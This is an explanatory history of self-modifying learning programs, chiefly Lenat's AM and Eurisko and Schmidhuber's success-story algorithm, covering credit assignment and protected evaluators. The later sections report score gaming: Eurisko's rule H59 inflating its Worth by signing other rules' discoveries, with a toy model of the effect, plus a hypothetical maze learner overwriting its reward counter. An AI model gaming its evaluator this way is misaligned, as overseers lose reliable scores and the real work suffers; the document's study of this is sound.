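# Programs that rewrote their own learning rules before the Gödel machine: Eurisko, the success-story algorithm and what went wrong

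## What it means for a program to change how it learns

A learning program gets better at a task through experience, but in most such programs people write the learning procedure in advance and experience does not change it. A self-referential learner can also change its own learning procedure. Between 1976 and 2003 a few researchers built programs of this kind. In 1976 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived Eurisko, a program whose rules could operate on other rules. Jürgen Schmidhuber, working first in Munich and later in Lugano, Switzerland, took up the subject in his 1987 diploma thesis. In the 1990s he built learners that rewrote the probabilities behind their own behaviour, while a fixed procedure, the success-story algorithm, undid changes that were not followed by faster reward. *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* (Schmidhuber, 2020) describes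 the motive: people had invented and hardwired all the widely used learning algorithms, and a machine might find better ones.

One example is a program that steers a simulated robot through a maze from a fixed start to a goal. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes mazes in which the robot could sense only whether the fields ahead and to its left and right were free. The environment returns a number called the reward. In one of the paper's experiments, the reward was 1 divided by the length of the route, so shorter routes received a higher reward.

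A learner's policy is the set of probabilities it uses to choose its next action. For a simple robot with four possible moves, it could be a table with one row for each step of the route and four probabilities in each row. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a policy as a strategy for future decisions. *Reinforcement learning with self-modifying policies* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Schraudolph, 1997) defines it more broadly as everything in the learner that can change, and defines a learning algorithm as whatever changes the policy. The two definitions refer to the same thing in an ordinary learner, whose learning algorithm is fixed. If the learning algorithm can itself change, the broader definition includes it in the policy.

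Some learners work with rules instead of probabilities. A heuristic is a rule of thumb, with conditions and actions, that guides a search and can be wrong. For example, the rule "If the way ahead is blocked and the left is open, turn left" helps a robot get through some mazes but sends it in circles in others.

The evaluator is the part of the system that scores results, rules or changes and so determines what is kept. In the maze, it is the code that counts steps, detects the goal and compares routes. Credit assignment means deciding which earlier rules or changes deserve credit for a later success. Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, defines machine learning itself as the science of credit assignment. Protected code is code that the learner cannot change, though the learner may run it or be judged by it.

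### Three maze learners

Consider first a plain learner, which changes only its answers. Each time the robot reaches the goal, the program makes the moves on the successful route more likely. Schmidhuber and colleagues used the following formula. If P is the probability of the move that the route used at some step, and γ (the learning rate) is a number between 0 and 1, then

new P = P + γ(1 − P),

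and the probability of every other move at that step shrinks by the factor (1 − γ). With four equally likely moves and γ = 0.2, the successful move rises from 0.25 to 0.40 and each of the others falls to 0.20. A second success by the same route gives 0.52 and 0.16. The robot finds the goal sooner and sooner. The formula, the value of γ and the occasions on which the program applies the formula all stay as the programmer set them.

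If γ is too small, the robot keeps wandering. If it is too large, the robot rarely tries alternatives to one lucky route, which slows it down when the goal moves. Schmidhuber and colleagues looked for good values by running their maze learners with every γ from 0.01 to 0.95 in increments of 0.01 and comparing the total number of steps taken. For the learner that used this formula with no further safeguard, the best value was 0.32 if the program wiped its probabilities whenever the set of goals changed, and 0.05 if it carried them over.

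A tuned learner automates that sweep. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) describes the usual arrangement as two loops. The inner loop is the plain learner. The outer loop runs it on a series of mazes, adjusts γ, and keeps the values that make the inner loop learn fastest. This improves the learning, but the outer loop can change only the quantities its designer made adjustable, and nothing in the system can modify the outer loop.

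One could add a third loop to tune the second, and then a fourth. Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, point out that automating the search for learning algorithms still leaves people to engineer the level above. This regress remains an open problem. *Greedy dynamical meta-learning* (2026) raises the question of whether to go on to meta-meta-learning and beyond, and proposes a compromise in which a network modifies its own weights inside an outer loop that adjusts very few parameters.

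The self-referential learner takes another way out. It puts the operation that changes probabilities among the actions that those probabilities select. The programming language in Schmidhuber (1994), in *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*, has an instruction called IncP, which picks one probability P in the policy and replaces it by

new P = 1 − 0.01c(1 − P),

where c is a whole number from 1 to 99, and multiplies the competing probabilities by 0.01c. For c = 80 this is exactly the plain learner's formula with γ = 0.2. In the plain learner, though, the programmer's code applies the formula after each success and always with the same γ. IncP stands in the list of instructions alongside addition, jumps and movement. It has its own probability of selection at each point in the program, and it reads c from a storage cell that earlier instructions can fill. The learner can therefore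 come to change its probabilities at different moments, by different amounts and in different places. It might, say, compute a large c when rewards are frequent and a small one when they have dried up. It can also make IncP itself more or less likely.

A sequence of instructions that changes how the program learns is a learning procedure that no one wrote. Because one such sequence can change how likely later ones are, the system has no separate levels for learning, learning to learn and so on.

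This freedom enlarges the search space, which Schmidhuber conceded is generally a handicap. All the probabilities start equal, so the first self-modifications (changes to the policy that the system itself computes and carries out) are close to random. He also conceded that on many toy tasks a conventional algorithm with some built-in knowledge would succeed sooner, but he hoped the learner would make up the difference over a long life. The system could not change the arithmetic of IncP, the minimum probability that kept every instruction possible, or the procedure that reviewed its changes afterwards.

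The same is possible with rules. "If a rule has often succeeded, write a more general version of it" can be applied to the left-turn rule or to itself. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat saw no need for a separate class of rules about rules, since one body of heuristics could work on both the maze and its own members.

Researchers disagree about how much of this counts as "learning to learn". A 2010 definition by Tom Schaul and Schmidhuber, which *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* adopts, covers any algorithm that uses experience to change some aspect of a learning algorithm so that it learns better afterwards. The tuned learner meets this definition. In a 2020 overview, Schmidhuber sets a stricter standard, saying that true metalearning is much more than adjusting such settings and requires a learning algorithm written in a language whose instructions can modify it. Schmidhuber and colleagues also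 held that a program has not learned to learn if it gets better at learning by luck, without measuring how early learning affects later learning. This condition is useful because a program may be able to rewrite its learning procedure but unable to tell whether a rewrite helped.

### Why changes to learning are hard to credit

Credit assignment is already difficult for ordinary moves. One of the 1997 mazes has a shortest route of 127 steps, and a reward at the end does not show which turns mattered. But because the walls don't move, the program can put the robot back at the start, change one turn and compare the results.

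A change to the learning procedure earns no reward directly. If the learner makes IncP more likely early in its life, the robot walks no better, and probably a little worse, because executing IncP takes time it could have spent walking. Any benefit has to come through later changes to the moves. If the robot reaches the goal twice as fast thousands of steps later, the cause may be the early change, any of the changes that followed it, or an easier stretch of maze. Schmidhuber and colleagues therefore measured a change by the average reward per unit of time since it took place, including reward that came after later changes that it may have made possible.

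Each change can be measured only once, because the learner's life runs only once and no one can replay it without the change. Schmidhuber acknowledged in 1994 that the system therefore never has proof that a given self-modification caused a rise in reward. The only evidence is one experience, and a change that looked useful may have been a fluke. In a footnote, he gave the example that a person might be punished tomorrow for scratching their ear ten years ago.

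According to the same report, changes may also interact, so that two modifications help together although each does harm alone. Suppose the robot usually turns right at one junction and left at the next, which leads to a small reward, while turning left and then right leads to a large one. If changing either turn alone leads to a dead end, an evaluator that checks after every change will reject both halves of the improvement. It has to wait until both changes are in place, and the learner loses reward in the meantime.

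The other difficulty is that learning and testing both use up a limited life. Schmidhuber and colleagues criticised existing methods for leaving this time out of the quantity they tried to maximise. The convergence proofs for Q-learning, a standard method for learning from reward, assumed an unlimited number of samples. As an invented example, suppose the robot lives for a million steps and one run through a maze takes 500. Trying a new turn takes one run, but to try a new way of learning, the program has to learn several mazes with it. Ten mazes at forty runs each would take 200,000 steps, a fifth of the robot's life.

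Lenat met the same problem with rules. Testing a rule took roughly ten times the effort of testing an ordinary concept, because it could mean creating and testing a dozen concepts along the way. In the extreme case, the value of a behaviour depends on everything that follows it. Schmidhuber (2003) observes in *Gödel Machines* that a straightforward test then takes the learner's whole life, so the learner could test only one program.

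A better way of learning mazes helps only if later mazes resemble earlier ones. Schmidhuber and colleagues opened their 1997 paper by pointing out that, mathematically, the solutions to arbitrarily chosen problems almost never share information, so transfer from one problem to the next is almost always impossible. They were reassured by the regularity of the real world, where learning easy tasks often does help with harder ones.

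### What may change, and who judges

Two design questions run through the whole history of these programs: what may the program change, and who judges the change?

The part of itself that a program can change ranges from a single number to every line of code. A program that can change more of itself can make improvements its designer did not foresee, but it can also break itself in more ways. Lenat stored Eurisko's control procedure, the loop that selects tasks and rules, in a form the program could edit so that it could improve its own control code. He reported that this "has always resulted in bugs", which he attributed to the program's inadequate mastery of programming. Schmidhuber's 1994 learner could modify only the probabilities of choosing its instructions. Each probability had a lower limit, so no change could permanently rule out an instruction.

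The judge can be a person, a fixed piece of code, or a part of the program that the program itself can rewrite. The last option lets the program cheat. If the maze learner can write to the counter that holds its reward, the quickest way to a high score is to write a large number there without moving the robot from the start. After trouble with rules that raised their own scores, Lenat put a small layer of Eurisko, which he called "protected code", out of its rules' reach. He also did part of the judging himself. Schmidhuber's 1994 design had an "unmodifiable top-level credit assignment strategy" from the outset, which kept or reversed changes according to the reward that followed.

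Protecting the evaluator stops a learner from tampering with it, but the evaluator can still measure the wrong thing. In a maze that never resets, a robot rewarded each time it touches the goal may collect the most reward by stepping on and off the goal square indefinitely. The more a program may change, the more of its evaluator someone has to put out of its reach or secure in another way.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003 is a theoretical design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has found a proof that the rewrite is useful. This history covers earlier programs, which had no such proofs and relied on scores, trial and error and, in the case of Lenat's program, Lenat's own opinion.

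## From AM to Eurisko, rules that work on rules

Eurisko grew out of AM, a program that Lenat wrote for his doctoral thesis at Stanford to explore elementary mathematics. Lenat (1976), in *AM*, described the program's task as proposing new concepts and plausible statements connecting them. It had no set problem to solve and could not prove anything. Lenat supplied 115 simple concepts from set theory, such as union and equality, and about 250 heuristics for extending them. AM could add concepts without limit, but it could not change or add to its heuristics. With Eurisko, Lenat tried to remove that restriction, and he based most of its design on how AM had succeeded and then stalled.

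### How AM found concepts by editing code

AM kept a record for each concept, with about 25 named fields such as its definition, examples and worth. Most fields started out blank, and all AM did was choose a field and try to fill it. It chose from an agenda, a list of tasks with the reasons for doing each one. AM took the task with the best reasons, then found and ran the heuristics that applied to it. A heuristic could fill in the field, add tasks to the agenda or create a new concept with more blank fields.

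In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat (1982) described a chain of tasks that led AM from sets to numbers. AM was looking for examples of equal sets, so it ran its equality test, a piece of Lisp code, on random pairs of sets. (Lenat wrote AM in the programming language Lisp, whose programs have the same form as its data, so one program can easily edit another.) Very few pairs passed, which triggered a heuristic that proposed finding a more general version of the test. The test compared the first elements of two lists and then applied itself to the remainders. Another heuristic weakened it by deleting one of these two steps. Deleting the repetition left a test that accepted any two lists with the same first element, which was of little use. When the comparison was deleted instead, the test accepted any two lists of the same length, and this gave AM the beginnings of a concept of number. AM went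 on to arithmetic and then to prime numbers, which it reached through a heuristic for examining extreme cases, here numbers with extremely few divisors.

Lenat later used a concept called SetOfSets to explain why such crude edits paid off so often. Its definition in AM was a short test on an object s:

`(AND (Apply* (Defn Set) s) (EVERY s (Defn Set)))`

The code checks that s is a set and that every element of s is also a set. To generalise it, AM could replace the word Set with List in both places. The edited code accepts lists of lists. Since AM represented a set as a list without repeated elements, the edited code accepts everything the original did, and more. AM then assumed that the new code defined some concept, opened a record for it and later looked for examples and patterns.

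This procedure doesn't depend on what a set is. Lenat concluded in 1983 that AM had been searching among short Lisp predicates (pieces of code that return true or false) and only indirectly among mathematical concepts. The search did well because Lisp is closely tied to the foundations of mathematics. Many basic mathematical ideas have short Lisp definitions, so a small change to one definition often produces another that a mathematician would recognise. Given this explanation, he wrote, "it appears much more like a fluke that AM worked".

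### Why AM stalled

Lenat counted a new concept as acceptable if mathematicians already had a name for it and AM had found some nontrivial conjecture about it. Of the first 200 concepts AM defined, 125 met this standard, but only 29 of the next 300 did. AM had begun to define concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even.

In 1982 Lenat blamed AM's slowdown on a shortage of heuristics. AM's heuristics suited sets, and it had none for numbers. It had defined primes from divisors, divisors from multiplication, multiplication from addition, and addition from the union of sets, so when it worked on pairs of primes that differ by two, the nearest specific heuristics were several definitions away. To test this explanation, Lenat added one heuristic by hand, which warned against conjectures connecting primes with addition, and restarted the program. AM found the same 29 good concepts as before,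 and the number of poor ones fell from 271 to 260. In another trial he instead added a broader heuristic that favoured conjectures connecting a concept with the terms of its own definition. This cut the poor concepts to 220 but lost two of the good ones, raising the share of good concepts from 9% to 11%. Lenat estimated that AM would need a few tens of new heuristics to keep up its original rate.

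By 1983 Lenat gave more weight to the length of the code. AM's definitions had grown from a couple of lines to half a page, and an edit that ignores meaning rarely turns half a page of working code into something else that makes sense. It is hard to separate this explanation from the shortage of heuristics, because the concepts furthest from set theory had both the longest definitions and the fewest heuristics. The experiment of adding heuristics tested only the shortage, and its effect was small.

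### Why heuristics were harder to edit than sets

If AM lacked heuristics, the obvious remedy was a program that could find them. Lenat based Eurisko on the assumption, stated in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (1983), that discovering heuristics is the same kind of work as discovering mathematical concepts, so a program like AM could do it once it also had records for heuristics. He began applying AM's heuristics to one another in 1976 and wrote that "time after time, the results were terrible."

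Each heuristic had two working fields, IF and THEN, and each field held a single block of Lisp code, often more than a page long. The kind of edit that had turned sets of sets into lists of lists now changed something in the middle of a long program. Lisp is also not especially suited to expressing heuristics, so a small change to the code of a good heuristic seldom produces another good one. The edited heuristics were almost always useless and often harmful. Lenat came to think that most fields were like heuristics in this respect, and that he had been lucky to start with mathematics, which was the exception.

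The solution took several years. Lenat looked for recurring code in the IF and THEN blocks. Many heuristics, for instance, printed a message as one of their last steps, so he defined a slot called ThenFinallyPrint, removed the printing commands from the THEN blocks and put the messages, in shorter form, in the new slot. He did the same for other kinds of test and action until no heuristic had a general IF or THEN slot. The average amount of code in a slot fell from 60 lines to 3, and according to Lenat the old editing operations again produced a high percentage of good heuristics.

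Short slots limit how much one edit can break, and each slot holds a predictable kind of code. For example, the slot ThenDefineNewConcepts held a series of commands for creating new records, usually by copying an old one with some changes. A heuristic that edited this slot could stick to changes that fitted this pattern, which it couldn't do with an undivided block of Lisp because there was no such pattern to follow.

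In the extreme case, Eurisko could create a whole heuristic by adding one word to a list. Its DefinedUsing slot recorded the concepts used to build a new one, and its GoodConjecUnits slot listed the concepts that appeared in good conjectures about that new concept. For primes, "divisors" appeared in both. Several other concepts had the same overlap, so a heuristic that looked for such overlaps added the word GoodConjecUnits to a list in the record for DefinedUsing, and the program noted the reason. From then on, whenever Eurisko built a concept from an older one, it looked for interesting conjectures connecting the two. Written out in full, this new heuristic would have a condition and an action.

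AM had lacked this piece of common sense. It had found both the unique factorisation theorem (every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way) and Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes), but it had no way to rank the first as more important. Because primes are defined by division, the new heuristic and a companion to it favour statements about multiplication and division over statements about sums. Lenat later argued that AM would have ranked the pair correctly with these two heuristics, but he reported no new run of AM to confirm this.

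A fixed set of slots would have filled up in time, as AM's definitions had, so Eurisko had heuristics for creating slots. One looked for any slot whose lists were about three times as long as the average and proposed dividing it. When Lenat applied Eurisko to microchip design, the slot called Parts grew to dozens and sometimes hundreds of entries for a single device, and Eurisko replaced it with separate slots for gates, wires and several types of region. On average, Eurisko defined one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found. In the end, Lenat thought a suitable set of slots mattered even more than new heuristics.

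### Units, slots and Worth

Eurisko stored each concept or rule as a unit, a record made up of named fields called slots. Sets, games, chip components, heuristics and the program's users all had units, and so did every kind of slot. A slot's unit specified what sort of entry the slot could hold and how it related to other slots. For example, the IsA slot listed the classes a thing belonged to, and its unit listed Examples as its inverse. If Eurisko added "weapon" to the IsA slot of a laser, it also added the laser to the Examples slot of "weapon".

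Some slots stored their contents directly, and others had only a definition in terms of other slots. When a heuristic needed the contents of an empty slot, Eurisko computed them from the definition and usually saved them for next time. This let Lenat divide the IF and THEN blocks into smaller slots without breaking the program. If any part of Eurisko still needed a heuristic's complete condition, the program assembled it from the smaller slots.

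Lenat published the unit for Generalize-rare-predicate, the heuristic that had led AM from equal sets towards numbers. A selection of its slots shows how little code each slot has to hold.

| Slot | Contents, in plain words |
|---|---|
| If truly relevant | The predicate comes out true less than 5% as often as the average predicate |
| If resources available | At least 10 seconds of processor time and 300 memory cells are free |
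| Then add task to agenda | Find generalisations of the predicate |
| Then conjecture | Generalisations of the predicate may be better than the predicate itself |
| Then modify slots | Lower the Worth of the predicate by 10% and of its specialisations by 50%; raise the Worth of its generalisations by 20% |
| Worth | 600 |
| Origin | A specialisation of the heuristic Modify-predicate |
| History | One good example, one bad example, 9.4 seconds of processor time on average |

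Worth was Eurisko's score, from 0 to 1000, for how useful a concept or rule had been. It influenced which tasks the program took up, which heuristics it preferred and which units it kept. A separate slot, MyWorth, scored a unit as a piece of data in the program, since a thing can be useful in its own field while its unit wastes the program's time, or the reverse. One unit described an energy gun, a weapon in a war game. Its Worth started at 500 and fell to 100 because simulated ships that carried the gun kept losing. Its MyWorth fell from 500 to 400 after Eurisko had spent some time comparing the gun with other weapons and found nothing of interest. According to Lenat, MyWorth reflected how compact a unit was, how little processor time it had wasted, how many interesting analogies had come from it and how many changes to it had been fruitful.

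The prefix "My" marked every slot that described the unit itself. A Creator slot in the energy gun's unit would have named the gun's inventor, while MyCreator named whoever had made the unit. In this case that was Lenat, who typed it in on 4 June 1981 by editing the unit for a nuclear missile. When the program made a unit, MyCreator named the heuristic responsible, and another slot recorded the task during which the heuristic had made it. Lenat kept these records, which are used for credit assignment, so that heuristics could look for patterns in them, for instance in everything that a certain new heuristic had produced.

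In Eurisko, ordinary heuristics did the evaluating, as the row "Then modify slots" in the table shows. They raised and lowered the Worth of other units, including other heuristics, as part of their actions, and no single procedure calculated Worth for every unit. One heuristic, for example, lowered the Worth of anything that had produced many results but no good ones, whether that was a mathematical operation, another heuristic or, in principle, itself. Any rule that could edit a unit could change that unit's score and the record of what had created it, which is how the rule H59 added its own name to other rules' discoveries.

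### Topics, tasks and rules

AM had one agenda, or list of tasks. Eurisko explored several fields and had a separate agenda for each of its main topics, initially eight, including number theory and games. With a single agenda, it could have jumped to another subject as soon as the current one's interest score dipped. Discoveries in a field tend to come in bursts with dull stretches in between, and Lenat thought that a researcher who switches subjects this way makes only superficial discoveries.

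Eurisko used its hierarchy of concepts to assign each new task to one or more agendas. If a heuristic proposed work on palindromic numbers, Eurisko followed the links from palindromes to more general concepts until it reached a topic. Palindromes are both numbers and symmetrical constructions, so the task went on the agendas for number theory and for aesthetics. When an agenda had more than four times as many tasks as the average, a heuristic recommended splitting it into about three. In one run Eurisko split the war game off from the topic of games, worked on it until its agenda had few tasks left, and merged it back some days later.

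The program ran as three nested loops. The outermost loop chose a topic and stayed with it for anything from minutes to, on rare occasions, days of processor time. The middle loop chose a task within that topic, such as finding examples of a concept. The innermost loop chose one heuristic at a time and carried it out, which was supposed to take about a minute. Each loop selected something, executed it, and reviewed what happened.

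To select a task, Eurisko took the highest-rated one on the agenda and checked whether the reasons for it still held, since reasons often went stale while a task waited. If the task's rating fell below that of the next one, Eurisko moved it down the list and checked the next. Once a task kept its place at the top, Eurisko could start on it without rechecking the others, because new reasons hardly ever appeared during a check and so their ratings would almost never have risen.

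To execute the task, Eurisko collected the heuristics attached to the relevant concept and its generalisations, a small fraction of all its heuristics. It carried out a heuristic's actions only if the heuristic passed a quick test, in the slot IfPotentiallyRelevant, and then a slower, more exact one, in IfTrulyRelevant. Eurisko could vary these steps. When time was short, it checked the resource conditions early, and for a vital task it might skip them. If there were many candidate heuristics, it might run one test on all of them and rank them before going further. It could even put together a new procedure of this kind for a particular task.

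After a task, Eurisko reviewed the time and memory used, how many heuristics had succeeded and whether the user was likely to still be interested. If the task had failed, Eurisko usually put it back on the agenda together with some new tasks that might remove the obstacle. When one of these succeeded, its own review was supposed to raise the priority of the original task. The review of a single heuristic was much simpler and recorded only how long it had run, how much space it had taken and which units it had created.

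Lenat stored this machinery in units as well. One unit described the general loop of selecting, executing and reviewing, and the three actual loops were specialisations of it. Eurisko's edits to this control code all failed, but storing it in units let the program explain to a user what it was doing and why. The program could also check its rules against the assumptions behind the design. For instance, the quick relevance test only makes sense if it is faster than the exact one. Heuristics that Eurisko had written broke this assumption many times, and because the timings were recorded, the program could detect and correct the fault. The timings also helped it detect when it was probably stuck in an endless loop.

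### One body of heuristics for every level

A heuristic was a unit like any other, so a heuristic that changed units could also change heuristics. Lenat therefore kept no separate class of "metarules", arguing that a program should draw a distinction only when it gains something by it. Eurisko later defined a class of rules that could work on other rules as well as on ordinary concepts. It kept the class because running such a rule on a rule took much longer than running it on an ordinary concept.

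One very general heuristic could write new ones. It looked for two slots of a unit that can hold the same type of thing, then wrote a heuristic recommending the case in which their contents are equal. Lenat described what it did with the unit for functions. From the slots for a function's two inputs, it produced a heuristic to study the case where both inputs are the same, which turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring. From the slots for an input and the output, it produced one to look for values that a function leaves unchanged. Both are good heuristics, but Lenat had given the first to AM by hand years earlier, so there the program had recovered a known rule from a more general one.

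Rules could also work on themselves. One heuristic was to create more specialised versions of anything that was only occasionally useful. It was itself only occasionally useful, so Eurisko applied it to itself and, Lenat reported, produced 298 variants. Lenat then ran the program again from the start, but kept the four new heuristics that Eurisko had given the highest Worth. Two were narrower versions of the specialising heuristic and replaced it, and the other two ruled out certain edits and duplicates.

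| Variants of the specialising heuristic | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| More specialised and potentially more useful | 2 | 2 |
| Apparently different, but the same in effect | 4 | 4 |
| Applicable less often, with the same actions | 180 | 9 |
| So narrow that they would practically never run | 107 | 20 |
| Wrong and harmful | 5 | 4 |

The second run took 75 tasks and 9 minutes of processor time, compared with 500 tasks and 34 minutes for the first. It got rid of most of the clutter and kept both promising variants. This is good evidence that Eurisko could write rules that improved its own search, but weaker evidence that the rules would help elsewhere, because the second run repeated the job from which the program had derived them. There were also still almost as many harmful variants as before, and Lenat found that he could exclude them only by adding heuristics by hand.

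Two useful variants in 298 is also far below the high percentage of good heuristics that Lenat reported a year later. The count may come from an earlier stage of the slot language, or specialisation may be an especially poor way to make heuristics. Lenat had reason to suspect specialisation, because he had gone through AM's 243 heuristics with Herbert Simon and Woody Bledsoe and found that most of the specialised ones did no better than the general ones above them. Fewer than fifty heuristics could replace the whole set. Specialising a heuristic should therefore usually produce one that is no more useful than the original.

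Occasionally, though, a self-edit produced a clear winner. One heuristic created new concepts by putting the contents of one slot into another. Eurisko applied it to itself, using the slot that checks for available time and the slot that holds the quick relevance test. The resulting variant applied only when there was plenty of processor time, which suited the heuristic because it was slow and tended to generate a lot of further work. As Eurisko kept running, the variant's Worth rose and the original's fell, until the program moved the original to an archive. Lenat gave no figures for the two scores.

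### A failed edit to the rule H12

The most complete account of a self-modification concerns a heuristic called H12. Lenat described what happened to it but not what it was for. H12 had run many times, and this triggered another heuristic, under which anything often used with success is worth generalising. That heuristic added the task of finding generalisations of H12 to an agenda, and Eurisko later took it up.

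Several heuristics could generalise a rule. One of them replaced AND with OR between the conditions in H12's quick relevance test. As an invented example, suppose the test was "the task is to find examples, and the concept has a definition". The edited test would pass for any task that involves finding examples and for any concept with a definition. Logically, this is a good generalisation, because the new test passes whenever the old one did and in other cases too.

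The new rule, H12′, passed its quick test much more often than H12 had, but the exact test in IfTrulyRelevant was unchanged and rejected all the additional cases. H12′ therefore never took effect where H12 would not have. Its quick test was not noticeably faster to run, and the program wasted an exact test on every additional pass. Eurisko detected that the edit had been a mistake and deleted H12′.

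It then wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have kept H12′ from surviving if it had existed earlier. Lenat listed three:

- never replace AND with OR in one of the condition slots of a heuristic;
- never generalise the quick relevance test of a heuristic;
- never change the main connective in any slot.

All three fit the one failure Eurisko had to learn from, but they differ widely in how much else they forbid. The last would rule out this kind of change in every slot of every unit, including the definitions of mathematical concepts, where such changes had worked well for AM. One failure is not enough to tell which description of the mistake is right, so Eurisko gave each new heuristic only some chance of being followed and kept detailed records of how it performed. The ban on replacing AND with OR eventually became permanent, as did a variant of the ban on generalising the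 quick test.

The episode narrowed Eurisko's search. H12 was no better than before, but later attempts to edit heuristics would waste less time. The new prohibitions changed how the program learned, since they governed how it could edit its rules from then on. Lenat gave no counts from before and after, so how much the prohibitions helped is unknown.

A similar edit could do more damage. Lenat had reported in 1982 that Eurisko once generalised the specialising heuristic by removing half of its quick test. The full test required that the task be to specialise something and that the program had not yet chosen a slot to work on. Without the second condition, the heuristic kept proposing slots after one had been chosen, filling the agenda with tasks and the system with unexamined new concepts. Another heuristic detected the flood. Eurisko deleted the faulty rule and again wrote new ones to prevent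 a recurrence, one of which prohibited replacing "and" with anything when editing a heuristic's conditions. This was among the four rules that Lenat kept for his second run. He called it completely new but added that Eurisko had used existing templates to write it, so the program's ability to draw such lessons depended partly on those templates.

Both faulty rules left traces that other heuristics could check. H12′ passed one test far more often than the next, and the damaged specialising heuristic suddenly produced many untouched concepts. Neither rule had changed the records Eurisko used to judge it.

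## The rules that defeated Eurisko's scoring

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999, just short of the maximum. Lenat was excited and examined the rule, but at first he could not understand why it was so valuable. After monitoring it closely, he found that whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of the conjecture's discoverers.

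H59 was a parasitic rule, one that gains score from the work of other rules without contributing to it. Eurisko had caught the faulty rule H12′ because its records showed that H12′ was wasting time. But H59 had altered the records about itself, so they credited it with helping to make one excellent discovery after another. A heuristic that relied on these records would have raised H59's Worth. A person had to find the fault, and he looked only because the score was so high.

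The journalist George Johnson (1984) gave a slightly different account in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*. He wrote that the rule searched the new concepts for those with the highest Worth and put its own name in their MyCreator slots. Lenat wrote of conjectures instead of concepts, and said the rule listed itself as one of several discoverers. Both versions agree on how the rule gained its score, but they are probably not independent, since Johnson had interviewed Lenat. Lenat published no code for H59 and did not explain how Eurisko came to write it.

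### How credit could go to the wrong rule

A log from 20 March 1981 shows how easily Eurisko could misplace credit. *Starting EURISKO* (Lenat, 1981) records that in this run the program worked mostly on H1, the heuristic for specialising anything that is only occasionally useful. Tasks on the agenda had a CreditTo label listing the rules responsible for them.

Such names affected which rules Eurisko deleted. After a task had created new units, a heuristic called H2 looked up the rules credited with those units and picked out any whose products had all gone unused. If such a rule had a Worth of 175 or less, H2 applied other rules that could learn from its failure, then deleted it.

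H1 filled in the CreditTo label itself, using code in one of its slots that contained the name H1. Eurisko could edit that slot like any other. Early in the run, Eurisko made a variant, H1-2, that proposed a slightly different kind of task but still had H1's name in the code for the label, so when H1-2 ran, its task went onto the agenda with the credit assigned to H1. A later edit produced a variant whose code credited H1-2. These were accidents of copying and substitution, and neither variant collected credit for itself. H59 may have started with a similar accident, though that is a guess.

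Rules also received credit for repeating one another. Eurisko had made five variants of H1 by the time it considered H1 again. One differed from the original only in its short description, and another only in a setting that controlled when it printed a message. The original and its variants made the same conjecture six times, and five different rules received credit for the six resulting tasks. No rule altered another's record here, but at least two of the five added nothing to what H1 already did.

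Eurisko also edited the scores themselves twelve times in the first 230 tasks, when it specialised units. For example, it gave a copy of H1 a Worth of 552 instead of H1's 713. All twelve edits lowered the score, so no copy gained from them. Other edits changed how variants of H1 scored their conjectures. One variant calculated with the Worth of H1-2 instead of H1's, and another stored the result in a new slot, Worth-2.

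### A toy model of H59's score

The following toy model is an illustration and not Lenat's method, since Eurisko had no single formula for Worth. Suppose that the program reviews each rule from time to time and moves its Worth part of the way towards the average Worth of the units that name it as a discoverer. If W is the rule's Worth and m is that average, then

new W = W + 0.2(m − W).

In the long run, a rule's score W settles at m, the average worth of the units that carry the rule's name.

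Suppose three honest rules each make ten conjectures between one review and the next, with Worths of 900, 850, 600, 500, 400, 300, 200, 100, 100 and 50, an average of 400. A fourth rule, the signing rule, makes no conjectures but adds its name to any with a Worth above 800. It signs the best two from each honest rule, which average 875. All four rules start with a Worth of 500.

| Reviews so far | Worth of an honest rule | Worth of the signing rule |
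|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 1 | 480 | 575 |
| 2 | 464 | 635 |
| 5 | 433 | 752 |
| 10 | 411 | 835 |
| Long run | 400 | 875 |

The honest rules produced everything of value, but each ends with less than half the signing rule's score because their failures count against them. The signing rule has no failures because it signs results only after they have been scored. With a threshold of 800, its score must settle above 800 however good or bad the honest rules are, as long as they sometimes produce something that good.

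Sharing the credit doesn't solve the problem. If the program divides the Worth of each conjecture equally among its discoverers, the signing rule receives 450 or 425 for each conjecture it signs and settles at 437.5. An honest rule now loses half the credit for its two best conjectures because the signing rule has signed them. It settles at 312.5, which is still behind.

A rule could also mix the two kinds of behaviour. Suppose a poor rule makes ten conjectures with an average Worth of 100 and also signs the six good ones, which it did not make. Its average is then about 391, almost the same as an honest rule's. Without the signatures its average would be 100, well below the level at which H2 deleted rules in the 1981 log. A score of 391 would not attract attention as H59's extraordinary score did.

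In this model a rule can't score higher than the best units that carry its name. So H59 could have reached 999 only if it put its name on conjectures that were almost at the maximum, or if Eurisko added points for successes without averaging them. The second seems more likely, since Eurisko's heuristics often adjusted Worth in steps. For example, one raised the Worth of a generalisation by 20%.

### How a high Worth brought further advantages

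Eurisko also used Worth to decide which rules to run. When several were relevant to a task, it preferred the one with the highestWorth, other things being equal. It also preferred rules that were more specific, faster, older or less likely to interrupt the user.

If a rule's share of the running time in the toy model is proportional to its Worth, each of the four rules starts with 25%. Once the scores have settled, the signing rule has 875 of the total Worth of 2,075, so it gets 42% of the time, and the three honest rules' combined share falls from 75% to 58%. The program now makes almost a quarter fewer conjectures. The signing rule's score doesn't fall, because it depends on the average Worth of what the rule signs, not on the number. The average Worth of new conjectures doesn't change either, so someone who watched only these averages would not notice that discovery had slowed.

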